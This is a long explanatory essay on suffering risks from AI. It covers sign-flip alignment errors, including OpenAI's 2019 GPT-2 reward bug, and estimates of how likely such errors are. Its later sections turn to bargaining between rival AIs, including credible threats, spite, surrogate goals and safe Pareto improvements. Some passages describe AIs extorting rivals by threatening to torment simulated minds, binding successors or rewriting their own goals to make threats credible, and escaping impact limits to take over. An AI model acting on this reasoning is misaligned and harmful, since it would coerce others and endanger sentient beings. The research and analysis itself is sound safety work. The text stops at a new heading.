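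An indifferent AI would use most of a star's energy for things other than minds, which weakens the case against it. This argument avoids that weakness, because an AI that aimed to create minds would use nearly all of the energy for them.

### Reversed values and misconceived happiness

In SignFlip, one of Tomasik's two cases, an AI contains a perfect numerical statement of human values, *V*, and its makers tell it to maximise *V*. An error adds a minus sign, so the AI maximises −*V* and therefore seeks the future that *V* ranks lowest. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, which is the worst possible use of those galaxies by human standards.

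The sign error in SignFlip could come from a cosmic ray that changes one bit of the computer's memory, though error-correcting memory could prevent this. Tomasik worries slightly more about human mistakes, and remembers college physics problems in which he got everything right except the minus sign. To catch such mistakes, independent teams could each write out the utility function and compare results. Tomasik presents SignFlip as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

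He has a real case of a reversed instruction. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that claimed to come from Google. The reply called it "a legitimate email" and told Podesta to change his password, and hackers got into his account. The man who wrote the reply later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His mistake did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done.

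In the other case, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI would probably work out eventually what the humans had meant, but it would correct the mistake only if its goal were to do what they meant rather than to produce more of what it already counts as happiness.

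Tomasik thinks the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds would be vastly less dense than in SignFlip, because nothing in the AI's design aims at suffering. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI in MisconfiguredMinds runs the 10²⁵ minds that one star could support, and a tenth of them, or 10²⁴, are seriously depressed. In SignFlip all 10²⁵ would suffer, ten times as many, and the AI would make each of them suffer as intensely as it could. If that were a thousand times as bad as depression, SignFlip would contain 10,000 times as much suffering. If an indifferent AI ran just as many minds and one in a billion suffered, there would be 10¹⁶ sufferers, a hundred million times fewer than in MisconfiguredMinds.

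The two cases also differ in whether the AI aims at suffering. The AI in SignFlip seeks suffering for its own sake, so it poses an agential s-risk. Tomasik calls the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds incidental, while DiGiovanni lists a very similar case among agential s-risks because the AI deliberately creates minds that are in fact suffering. Tomasik's label seems better, because the AI would have no reason to reject a design for minds that really were happy if it scored as well on the AI's faulty measure and took the same resources.

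### When better values do more harm

If an AI's values might be reversed, a more precise description of what people care about (*V*) is more dangerous, because it lets the AI find more precisely what they would hate most. Tomasik gives the example of someone who persuades the public to care about insects. This might spare a great many insects in an ordinary future, but in SignFlip it would add astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches.

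MisconfiguredMinds can have a similar effect. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. By their own standards, an AI that learned to care about cows but built them wrongly would cause more suffering than one that built only humans wrongly. Tomasik admits that neuron count is a crude guide to the computing power required.

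The safest moral theory to give an AI depends on which error one expects. Classical utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering, and negative utilitarianism, which aims to reduce suffering, have the same worst outcome. The SignFlip scenario, in which the AI pursues the opposite of its goal, is therefore equally bad under both. A theory that counted only happiness would be safer in that scenario, because an AI that minimised happiness would have no reason to create pain. But that theory would also tell an AI to fill the universe with minds, which is how the MisconfiguredMinds scenario begins. A negative utilitarian AI would not try to do this.

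Tomasik finds milder versions of the problem in ordinary life. Some Buddhists have a tradition of releasing animals that are about to die. It has become a business in which people buy animals to free them, and in some places hunters wait to recapture the released birds and sell them again. If nobody cared about animals, nobody would trap birds for this purpose. The example shows that near misses don't require a single all-powerful AI with an exact utility function. It is weaker evidence that imperfect concern is worse overall than indifference, since Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes.

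### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik argues that the balance could be different for a powerful AI. Paperclips are rare compared with how many there could be, so an AI that was meant to maximise them but minimised them instead would eliminate very few. Suffering may also be rare compared with how much there could be, but the aim is to reduce it. If so, an AI that minimises suffering can prevent only the small amount that would otherwise have existed, while one with the opposite goal can add an enormous amount.

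Let *M* be the most suffering that could exist in the part of the universe that intelligence from Earth can reach. Tomasik supposes that the default future contains, in expectation, a millionth of *M*. Giving an AI concern for suffering can then prevent at most that much, but if the chance of a reversal is *p*, it also adds *p* × *M* to the expected total. If *p* is higher than one in a million, the concern does more harm than good in expectation. At one in 100,000, the expected harm would be ten times the greatest possible benefit.

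The arithmetic is correct, but Tomasik made up the millionth for illustration, and it has to describe a future in which nobody gives a powerful AI any concern for suffering. Suppose instead that developers would by default build an AI with ordinary human values, and that this AI had a one in a thousand chance of reversal. The default future would then already contain at least a thousandth of *M* in expectation. Because ordinary human values include a dislike of suffering, adding an explicit rule against it might increase the danger very little. The calculation is therefore mostly an argument against giving an AI human values, and only a weak argument against adding concern for suffering to an AI that will have those values anyway.

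Tomasik also assumes that a reversed AI would produce the maximum amount of suffering, *M*. It might produce less if other AIs limited it or if it understood suffering poorly. If it produced only a share *g* of *M*, and the default future contained a share *f*, the break-even chance would be *f*/*g*. The table gives some examples.

| Suffering in the default future, as a share of *M* | Break-even chance if a reversed AI reaches *M* | Break-even chance if it reaches a hundredth of *M* |
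|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| One in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Tomasik also assumes, in the AI's favour, that an AI whose values are not reversed would prevent all the default suffering. If it prevented only half, the break-even chance would be half as large. His calculation treats a tiny chance of *M* as equal to a certainty of the corresponding fraction of *M*, which people who distrust very small probabilities will not accept.

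Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does harm overall. He suspects such concern is quite positive among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about trying to write it into an AI.

### The reward bug of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports a sign error of this kind, which occurred at OpenAI that year. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers read four continuations at a time and picked the happiest. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, *r*. GPT-2 then learned to write text that scored well.

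A language model trained only to maximise a score tends to stop writing English. In one test, such a model produced phrases like "flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model's language. Training maximised *r* − *βK*, where *r* is the score, *K* measures the departure and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, the trained model gives each continuation a probability proportional to *ρe*^(*r*/*β*), where *ρ* is its probability under the original model. It then writes natural text with a strong bias towards high scores.

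While reorganising the code, someone on the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model produced low-scoring text that stayed close to natural language. The formula effectively became *ρe*^(−*r*/*β*). Suppose a happy continuation scored 2 and an equally natural one scored −2, with *β* equal to 1. The intended model would have been about 55 times as likely to produce the happy one as the other, and the bug reversed those odds.

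The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Explicit text therefore ranked lowest, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. OpenAI's account, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the problem by allowing any labeller to stop the training.

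The bug shows that competent researchers can accidentally reverse a system's goal without making it useless, which is what SignFlip requires. But "maximally bad" here means bad by the standards of one reward model. GPT-2 could only write text and could not resist correction, and anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem. The case is therefore much better evidence that sign errors happen than that one could persist in an AI capable of taking over the world.

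### Where the estimate of 1 in 30,000 comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, has informally put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. The figure comes from *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the OpenAI bug. One participant argued that people would turn off an AI with reversed goals, as OpenAI had done, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. Kokotajlo replied that this had lowered his estimate about tenfold. Asked by the participant for his original estimate, he said he had not had a specific number in mind but would probably have said something like 1 in 3,000, also give or take a factor of ten, which becomes 1 in 30,000 after the tenfold reduction.

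The argument that persuaded Kokotajlo was partly wrong about the history, since nobody at OpenAI turned the system off during the run. Its more important claim, that an AI that starts out ignorant would show its reversed goal long before it could hide anything, does not depend on what OpenAI did. Kokotajlo still worried that an important AI might learn faster than people expect, that the humans in charge might be grossly negligent, or that the AI might never go through a stage when it was misaligned but too stupid to be dangerous.

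The participant who had argued with Kokotajlo gave a much lower figure. If an AI started with no knowledge and was trained on the reverse of the intended goal, they thought the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed was under one in a million. They had made this mistake many times, and the system usually learned nothing. Their main reason for not going lower was that they distrusted very small probabilities. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Kokotajlo's includes the chance that the bug happens at all, while the lower one assumes that it has happened and is about extinction, not torment.

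The lower estimate also depends on the AI starting without knowledge. The same participant thought the bug more plausible in an AI that knew a great deal about the world before its makers gave it a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. GPT-2 partly fit this description. It had learned to write from a large body of text before anyone trained it to be cheerful, which is why it remained fluent when the sign flipped. But it was not designed to take an exact goal and interpret it literally.

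Someone else in the discussion thought the probability must be close to zero, because the AI would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit. This would be a strong objection if near-perfection were an unlikely accident, but alignment researchers are trying to achieve it, and the more likely they seem to succeed, the weaker the objection is.

Kokotajlo's figure is 33 times Tomasik's threshold of one in a million. On Tomasik's assumption about the default future, giving an AI concern for suffering would then do harm in expectation if a reversed AI caused more than 3% of the possible suffering. But if the default future contained one ten-thousandth of *M*, giving the AI that concern would reduce expected suffering even at Kokotajlo's figure. Kokotajlo's figure and Tomasik's assumption are both guesses, and either could be wrong by more than a factor of 33.

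### The risk curve

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. A government collects nothing at a rate of 0%, and nothing at 100% if people stop working, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik's curve relates near-miss risk to the amount of alignment research. If nobody did any, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk would be practically zero. The risk would also be zero if the research succeeded perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between, so more alignment research increases the risk if the world is to the left of the peak and reduces it if the world is to the right.

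Near-miss risk is the chance that an AI's goals concern minds at all, multiplied by the chance that such goals contain a disastrous error. The curve's shape depends on these two probabilities. Suppose early research raises the first from 10% to 90% and lowers the second from 80% to 50%. The risk then rises from 8% to 45%. If later research lowers the chance of error to 10%, the risk falls to 9%.

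These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the left end of the curve. Tomasik assumes that an AI nobody had tried to align would not care about minds. Language models learn from human writing, and might pick up goals that involve people even if nobody worked on alignment. If the chance that their goals concerned minds were 90% from the start, near-miss risk would be 72% at that point and every improvement in accuracy would reduce it. Tomasik's assumption therefore matters more than any estimate of how far alignment research has come, and experiments on how models generalise from harmful training data bear on it.

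Plotting alignment research on a single axis also ignores differences between kinds of research. For example, a check that caught sign errors would reduce near-miss risk on either side of the peak. DiGiovanni likewise thinks that slightly better alignment could increase the risk, but lists research on designs that avoid near misses among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks.

### Tomasik's doubts about the total

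A high near-miss risk does not show that nearly aligned AIs cause the most suffering overall, because the curve leaves out every other source of suffering. Tomasik does not think it is obvious that they do. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid creating the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if it needed to. Many nearly aligned AIs might also misunderstand what a mind is. An AI that mistook a short looping program for a happy person might fill galaxies with programs that feel nothing, and so cause less suffering than an AI that understood people perfectly.

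The first of these doubts is weaker than it looks if an indifferent AI makes only one in a billion of its minds suffer. With the numbers above, the totals would be equal only if each victim of the paperclip maximiser suffered a hundred million times as badly as a depressed mind in MisconfiguredMinds. But the share of minds that suffer could be far higher if pain were efficient for some common job, and the indifferent AI could then easily cause more suffering. The doubt about misunderstood minds is harder to answer because nobody knows which mistakes an AI would make about consciousness.

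Tomasik thinks that SignFlip, and more realistic errors like it, might be so terrible that nearly aligned AIs would be the most dangerous kind even if such errors were very unlikely. He adds that he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. The view that a nearly aligned AI is worse than an indifferent one therefore depends mostly on the least likely errors. If those are left out, it is unclear which kind of AI would cause more suffering.

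### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

If so, preventing the rarest cases might bring most of the achievable benefit. Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses could do more by promoting research on how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research. He recommends a principle from Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last updated by Eliezer Yudkowsky in December 2017. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The principle is that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, so that no simple accident could turn one into the other. An AI that maximises an exact statement of human values violates this principle, because flipping one sign would turn it into the worst possible AI.

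According to Arbital, adding a decoy to an AI's human values would fail as a safeguard against a sign flip. The decoy would make the AI treat a certain meaningless string of characters written on a piece of paper as the worst possible outcome. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But a clever AI would notice that nobody would ever have a reason to write the string except that its own goal mentions it. To prevent the string from being written, it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built, and the successor would have no protection. A decoy based on something that would happen occasionally anyway might last longer, but designers would have to weight it so that a working AI spent little effort preventing it.

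Arbital's preferred approach is to give an early AI no description of what people consider worse than death. The AI would not need one, or a full description of human values, because it would carry out only limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. Flipping the sign of its goal might still kill everyone, but would not make it seek to torture people. Arbital accepts that designers cannot stay as far from building an AI that would cause extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Far fewer possible designs lead to fates worse than death, so those designs are easier to stay well away from.

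People who train an AI on labelled examples could apply the principle by giving the same "bad" label to death and everything worse than death. OpenAI's labellers did something like the opposite in 2019, because their instructions singled out explicit text as especially bad. The model produced explicit text when the sign of its reward was flipped.

One drawback is that early AIs could not learn human values in general, so they could not use those values to build a very good future. Another is that an AI that gave death and torture the same label would not prefer one to the other. A reader noted in a comment on the Arbital page that such an AI would be indifferent if it had to choose between human extinction and something far worse. It would also ignore a severely ill person who begged to die.

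A second reader doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate. To learn that someone values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that with being in pain. The problem is harder for language models, which read about pain during ordinary training. The principle might survive if an AI could know about suffering without having a goal that refers to it, because flipping the sign of the goal would then not single out suffering. But Arbital admits that a simple accident might connect that knowledge to the goal, even in an AI that learned only from examples with a single "bad" label.

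The remedy also results in an indifferent AI. Arbital's limit on unapproved effects would keep it from running a workforce across many galaxies, but only while the limit held. If the AI escaped the limit and took over, it would probably not torment anyone for its own sake, but it would not care whether its workers or simulations suffered.

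## The view that several competing AIs are more dangerous than one

Some researchers think that much of the risk of astronomical suffering comes from how several powerful AIs with different goals would treat one another. These AIs would have rivals to compete with and threaten, while an AI that ruled alone would have none. The main defenders of this view work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose review of 2025 describes its research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

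People who hold this view worry that competition might favour digital workers that are productive but miserable, and that an AI might create suffering on purpose to hurt or coerce a rival.

### Competition among digital minds

An AI with no rivals can tolerate some waste. If its goals give even slight weight to avoiding suffering, it can choose painless methods that use 1% more resources, with little effect on its other goals. An AI that has to compete may fall behind its rivals each time it does this.

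In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an economy in which owners can copy digital workers very cheaply. The number of workers then grows until each one earns barely enough to pay for its own computing. Whether these workers enjoy their lives depends largely on whether enjoyment helps them work.

A simple growth model shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose miserable workers are 1% more productive than contented ones, so their owners can make 1% more copies in each round. If one worker in a million is miserable at the start, miserable workers will be as numerous as contented ones after about 1,400 rounds, and will outnumber them by about a million to one after another 1,400.

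Competition leaves a caring AI with fewer spare resources to use on avoiding pain. Rival AIs could therefore end up treating their workers as an indifferent AI would, even if none of them was indifferent.

The same growth model implies that if contented workers were 1% more productive, they would displace the others just as quickly, even if some owners were sadists. This would support Robin Hanson's hopeful forecast for emulated workers. DiGiovanni cites Hanson and others for the idea that digital minds could be more productive than biological ones and easier to design for happiness. Competition therefore makes suffering more likely only if pain is efficient for some common job, and nobody knows whether it is. Rival AIs might also agree to ban painful designs, but they would need a way to detect cheating.

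### A threat between two AIs

An AI could threaten to cause suffering whether or not pain makes anyone work better. Suppose AI A wants ten stars that AI B controls. B cares about suffering and A does not. A threatens to use the energy of two of its own stars to run minds in torment unless B hands over the ten. B thinks this would be as bad as losing 30 stars. The table counts gains and losses in stars.

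| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| A makes the threat and B gives in | +10 | −10 |
| B refuses and A does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −2 | −30 |

Both AIs do worst in the last row. The table leaves out the victims, who have no part in the bargaining. There would be 2 × 10²⁵ victims at Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds per star.

Once B has refused, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so B might reasonably treat it as a bluff. An AI could make its threat credible by removing its own freedom to back down, for example by building a successor that must follow through. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might change its own goals to become better at promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. For this to work, other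 agents would need to see at least part of the new goals. Such a change would be another strategic exception to the argument that an AI would keep its goals unchanged.

If B can see that the threat is real, B loses less by giving in, so it is puzzling that A would ever have to carry it out.

### Why an AI might carry out a losing threat

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces a series of essays on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad abilities like those of humans. One essay, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations of why rational states go to war. Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that everyone involved would prefer. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases,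 rational agents end up in costly conflicts only because of private information, an inability to make binding promises, or a failure to coordinate.

A may have no private information about how B will respond. Let *q* be the chance that B gives in. If A is bound to carry out its threat when B refuses, each threat gains A an average of 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) stars, which is positive whenever *q* is more than one in six. A could therefore expect to gain from making such threats even if four out of five failed, and each failure would mean torment for 2 × 10²⁵ minds.

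B could prevent this by proving in advance that it would refuse. But B would claim to be stubborn whether or not it was, so A has little reason to believe it without proof. Letting A inspect B's code might provide the proof, but might also reveal a weakness that A could exploit.

B may also refuse because A cannot credibly promise to stop making demands. If A can return with the same threat next year, B gains very little by giving up ten stars. After giving in three times, B would have lost as much as by refusing the first time. Clifton gives the example of a country that attacks a rival because the rival will soon be much stronger. The rival could prevent the war by committing to stay weak, or to compensate the other country for its worse bargaining position, but only if the commitment is believable. AIs that can improve themselves quickly might often be in this position.

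The third problem can arise even when both sides can make binding commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each takes a while to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the two are incompatible.

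This can happen even if neither AI is stupid. Suppose that each expects the other to demand either 40% or 50%, and that incompatible demands leave both with nothing. An AI that demands 50% then expects to get it for certain, but demanding 60% is better on average if the chance that the other will settle for 40% is more than five in six. Two AIs with different standards of fairness might each be that confident, because each thinks its own claim is obviously stronger, and they would then both demand 60% and fight.

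Clifton thinks better technology for making commitments would not remove this problem, since an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Such technology might even make matters worse. In the example of A and B, A makes its threat only because it can commit to carrying it out.

### How training could select for spite

So far, A has wanted the stars and been indifferent to B's loss. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss AIs that want their rivals to lose. They define spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". A terminal preference is a desire for something for its own sake.

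A little spite can make a threat worth making even when it is much less likely to succeed. Suppose A values each star that B loses at a twentieth of a star of its own. Carrying out the threat then gives A satisfaction worth 1.5 stars but loses it 2, so a failed threat leaves A only half a star worse off. A successful threat is worth 10.5 stars to A. A would therefore gain on average from making the threat if the chance of success was above one in 22, compared with one in six without spite. If A valued each star B lost at more than a fifteenth of a star of its own, it would prefer to carry out the threat and would not need to bind itself to do so.

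But an AI that spiteful would be bad at extortion. It would enjoy tormenting B's favourite kind of mind even after B gave in, so B would have no reason to give in. Vengefulness, which is spite towards those who refuse, would be much more useful for extortion because B could avoid the punishment by complying. This is why the phrase "at least under some conditions" matters in Macé and colleagues' definition.

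Nobody would need to design such an AI deliberately. Clifton points out that biologists and game theorists have studied how evolution can favour spite, and that training could apply similar pressure if it selected the agents that did best relative to their opponents. Suppose an agent can either add one point to its own score or give up one point to lower its opponent's score by three. The second choice leaves it with a lower score but a bigger lead, so training that selected only for the lead would favour the harmful choice.

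This pressure should be strongest in contests between two agents. In a contest among a hundred, an agent that gives something up to hurt one opponent also helps the other 98, who give up nothing. Developers could therefore reduce the danger by changing how they score training games, starting with those for two players, although Clifton notes that a good fix should not make the agents less competitive.

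An AI might also learn spite from people. DiGiovanni cites the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a possible case of a model imitating human vengefulness. Only experiments can show how common such tendencies are in current models.

Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that conflict wouldn't make it worse off. He is more concerned about milder spite, which would leave fewer peaceful outcomes both sides would accept. An AI that likes taking risks could have the same effect without being spiteful.

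### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an AI's makers give it so that others who make threats will target that goal instead of what the makers care about. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017.

Suppose B builds a successor that minds the simulation of clouds, which harms nobody, as much as it minds the torment of conscious beings. A can now threaten to simulate clouds with its two stars, and the successor will respond exactly as it would have to the original threat. The table shows the two possible results, again in stars.

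| What happens | A | The successor, by its own goals | What B originally cared about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor gives in | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| The successor refuses and A simulates clouds | −2 | −30 | 0 |

A has lost nothing, because its threat works as often as before and takes the same resources. If the chance of success is one half, B's expected loss falls from 20 stars to five, and the expected number of tormented minds falls from 10²⁵ to zero. A threat to do something harmless normally has no force, but the surrogate goal is designed to give it some.

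Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out that B would not need to work out whether A was likely to make a threat, as it would if it offered A concessions in advance. They also note two difficulties. First, if the successor dislikes clouds and torment equally, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. B could solve this by making the successor slightly less willing to give in to threats of torment, but the successor would then behave differently towards an opponent that did not understand the arrangement. Second, A must believe that the goal is real, and it has good reason to suspect a trick because B would benefit if A wasted its threats on clouds.

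Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to both threats equally often.

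Explaining the idea to a model in its instructions worked badly, but two other methods did much better. One was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired responses. The other split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. Because the last conversation did not mention surrogate goals, the model could not reason that the threat was harmless and ignore it.

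The researchers also checked whether the prospect of burning money now affected the models' choices when nobody was making a threat. On 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple instruction changed them by more than 10% when the models didn't use step-by-step reasoning.

These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the experiment tested only the target of the threat, not whether a threatening AI would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also negotiate or defend itself. The experiment used GPT-3.5, fine-tuned in 2024, so the results show little about how well much stronger models would do.

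### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a broader idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé, defines this using a function *f* that replaces each set of strategies *p* with another set, *f*(*p*). The function is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every *p*, every player does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*.

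Another example is a simulated war. Two AIs agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to reach a deal, they simulate the war instead of fighting it and accept the result. They do not need to share a view of what is fair, or even agree about who would win.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. Each player instead picks one of two tokens, which stand for daring and swerving, and a binding contract turns each pair of tokens into real actions and payments.

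| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the strategy of the game. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the other player's chance of swerving is more than five in six. The players should therefore choose as they would have before, but no result is worse for either of them and most are better.

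The extra value comes from an option in the original game that gives one player 8 and the other nothing. Neither player would choose to get nothing, but the contract can require it and then share the 8. The contract still does not rule out disaster. If both players choose the daring token, it runs a lottery worth an average of −2 to each, with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash. In a war between AIs, a risk of that size could mean an enormous amount of expected suffering.

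Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and looked for safe Pareto improvements. Contracts with payments made these improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because the payments created new ways to divide the gains. Games with random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real conflicts between AIs would allow such contracts.

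Their most widely applicable method lets players sell an outsider the right to a payment if the game goes badly. The players keep the sale price whatever happens, and almost any game then allows an improvement. This would be hard to arrange after a takeover if two AIs controlled everything within reach, because there would be no outsider to buy the contract, unless separate groups of AIs had separate disputes and could trade contracts with each other.

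### Whether AIs would agree to them

A change that would benefit everyone may still fail if someone has a reason to reject it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists safe Pareto improvements as one of the Center's two research streams in the first half of 2026, and much of the remaining work concerns this problem.

The main worry is that an AI may demand more than it otherwise would if a failed negotiation leads only to a simulated war, much as people may take more risks when they are insured. Its rival, expecting this, may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure the rival. One is that the AI makes the same demands whether or not the rival takes part. The other is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known that the rival would not take part.

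An AI can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most rivals to accept a simulated war, although it would have demanded only 50% from a rival it knew would insist on a real one. A rival who refuses the simulated war then faces a more aggressive opponent. DiGiovanni says it is an open question how exactly rivals would judge whether demands had risen.

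The 2024 paper on program games found conditions under which both AIs would choose to take part and neither would end up worse off than if it had accepted all the other's demands. Two AIs that both demanded 60% would then each get at least 40% instead of going to war. But the proof assumes that the AIs make their commitments independently, that each can verify how the other would have behaved in other circumstances, and that neither expects to be punished for taking part. DiGiovanni thinks the first assumption may be unnecessary, but has not yet settled this.

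Early decisions could also make these agreements impossible. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a precaution, forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. Surrogate goals may also have to come before any other bargaining commitments. An AI that knew its successor would face only harmless threats would have less reason to be careful than one that feared real threats, so it might lock in reckless demands.

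DiGiovanni nevertheless expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He argues for working on them now because their use is not certain enough, given how terrible the conflicts could be. He does not claim that AIs will probably torture minds that their rivals care about.

### Could capable AIs avoid war?

There is a good case that competing AIs could make deals with each other. An AI could give a rival a copy of itself to inspect, whereas human governments cannot read each other's minds. If inspection would reveal too much, copies of both AIs could examine each other in isolation and report only what the AIs needed to know to make a deal. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake".

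Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough. AIs may become able to start a devastating war before they can build transparent successors. An AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals. Some civilisations may be so complex that the only way to find out whether they would fight is to run a computationally demanding simulation of them. Most of these problems belong to a fairly short period early in the development of powerful AI, but a commitment that an AI made in that period could last much longer.

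An AI with a large enough lead could also end the rivalry quickly by defeating the others before they could do much harm. What happened next would depend on the winner's goals. Conflict is therefore a worry only if at least two AIs can hurt each other badly and neither can easily win. This is less likely after a sudden takeover by one system than after a gradual loss of human control to many, though even an AI that ruled Earth alone might one day meet an AI from another civilisation.

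*The polarity problem* argues that worlds with several powerful AIs tend to be safer than worlds with one. This could be compatible with the Center's view. Rival AIs might stop each other from exterminating humanity but still have more reason than a lone AI to make threats, so several AIs could reduce the chance of extinction while increasing the chance of something worse.

### Does an aligned AI attract threats?

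Two paperclip maximisers could fight a long war without hurting any sentient being. Each would threaten the other's paperclips, because neither would give up anything to prevent suffering. Threatening to torment minds makes sense only against an AI that cares about those minds, such as one that shares human values.

Aligning an AI could therefore make it a target. This differs from a near miss because the AI has the concern for suffering that its makers wanted, and a rival exploits that concern.

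There are limits to how well such threats would work. The target has to believe that the threatened minds would be conscious. In the example of A and B, B will give up ten stars to avoid a loss of 30 only if it thinks the chance that the minds can suffer is more than one in three. A rival could instead threaten living humans, whose ability to suffer nobody doubts, but there would be far fewer of them. An aligned AI might also adopt a surrogate goal, or show convincingly that it never gives in to threats.

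But alignment does not guarantee that an AI will bargain well. An aligned AI could still make a rash commitment because its operators told it to. Clifton suggests writing instructions for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in their AIs. The aim would be to start the AIs off well enough to avoid disastrous early commitments, without first solving every problem in bargaining theory.

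It also matters whether the other AIs are aligned. If A cared about suffering as much as B did, it would lose 32 stars rather than two by carrying out its threat. The threat would then be worth making only if B had more than a 76% chance of giving in, compared with 17% if A were indifferent. Two indifferent AIs would have no reason to threaten each other with torment, and two aligned ones would lose a lot by carrying out such threats. The threats would be most attractive to an indifferent AI facing an aligned one. Making some powerful AIs care about suffering could therefore increase this particular risk until nearly all of them did.

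## The view that takeover would bring death or tolerable survival, not vast suffering

Sceptics expect a misaligned AI that took over to kill people, or to let them live without power, and to fill the rest of the universe with things that feel nothing. They accept that it could use workers that suffer, pursue a slightly wrong idea of happiness, or torment minds to threaten a rival, but they doubt that this would happen on an astronomical scale.

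### Few goals call for suffering

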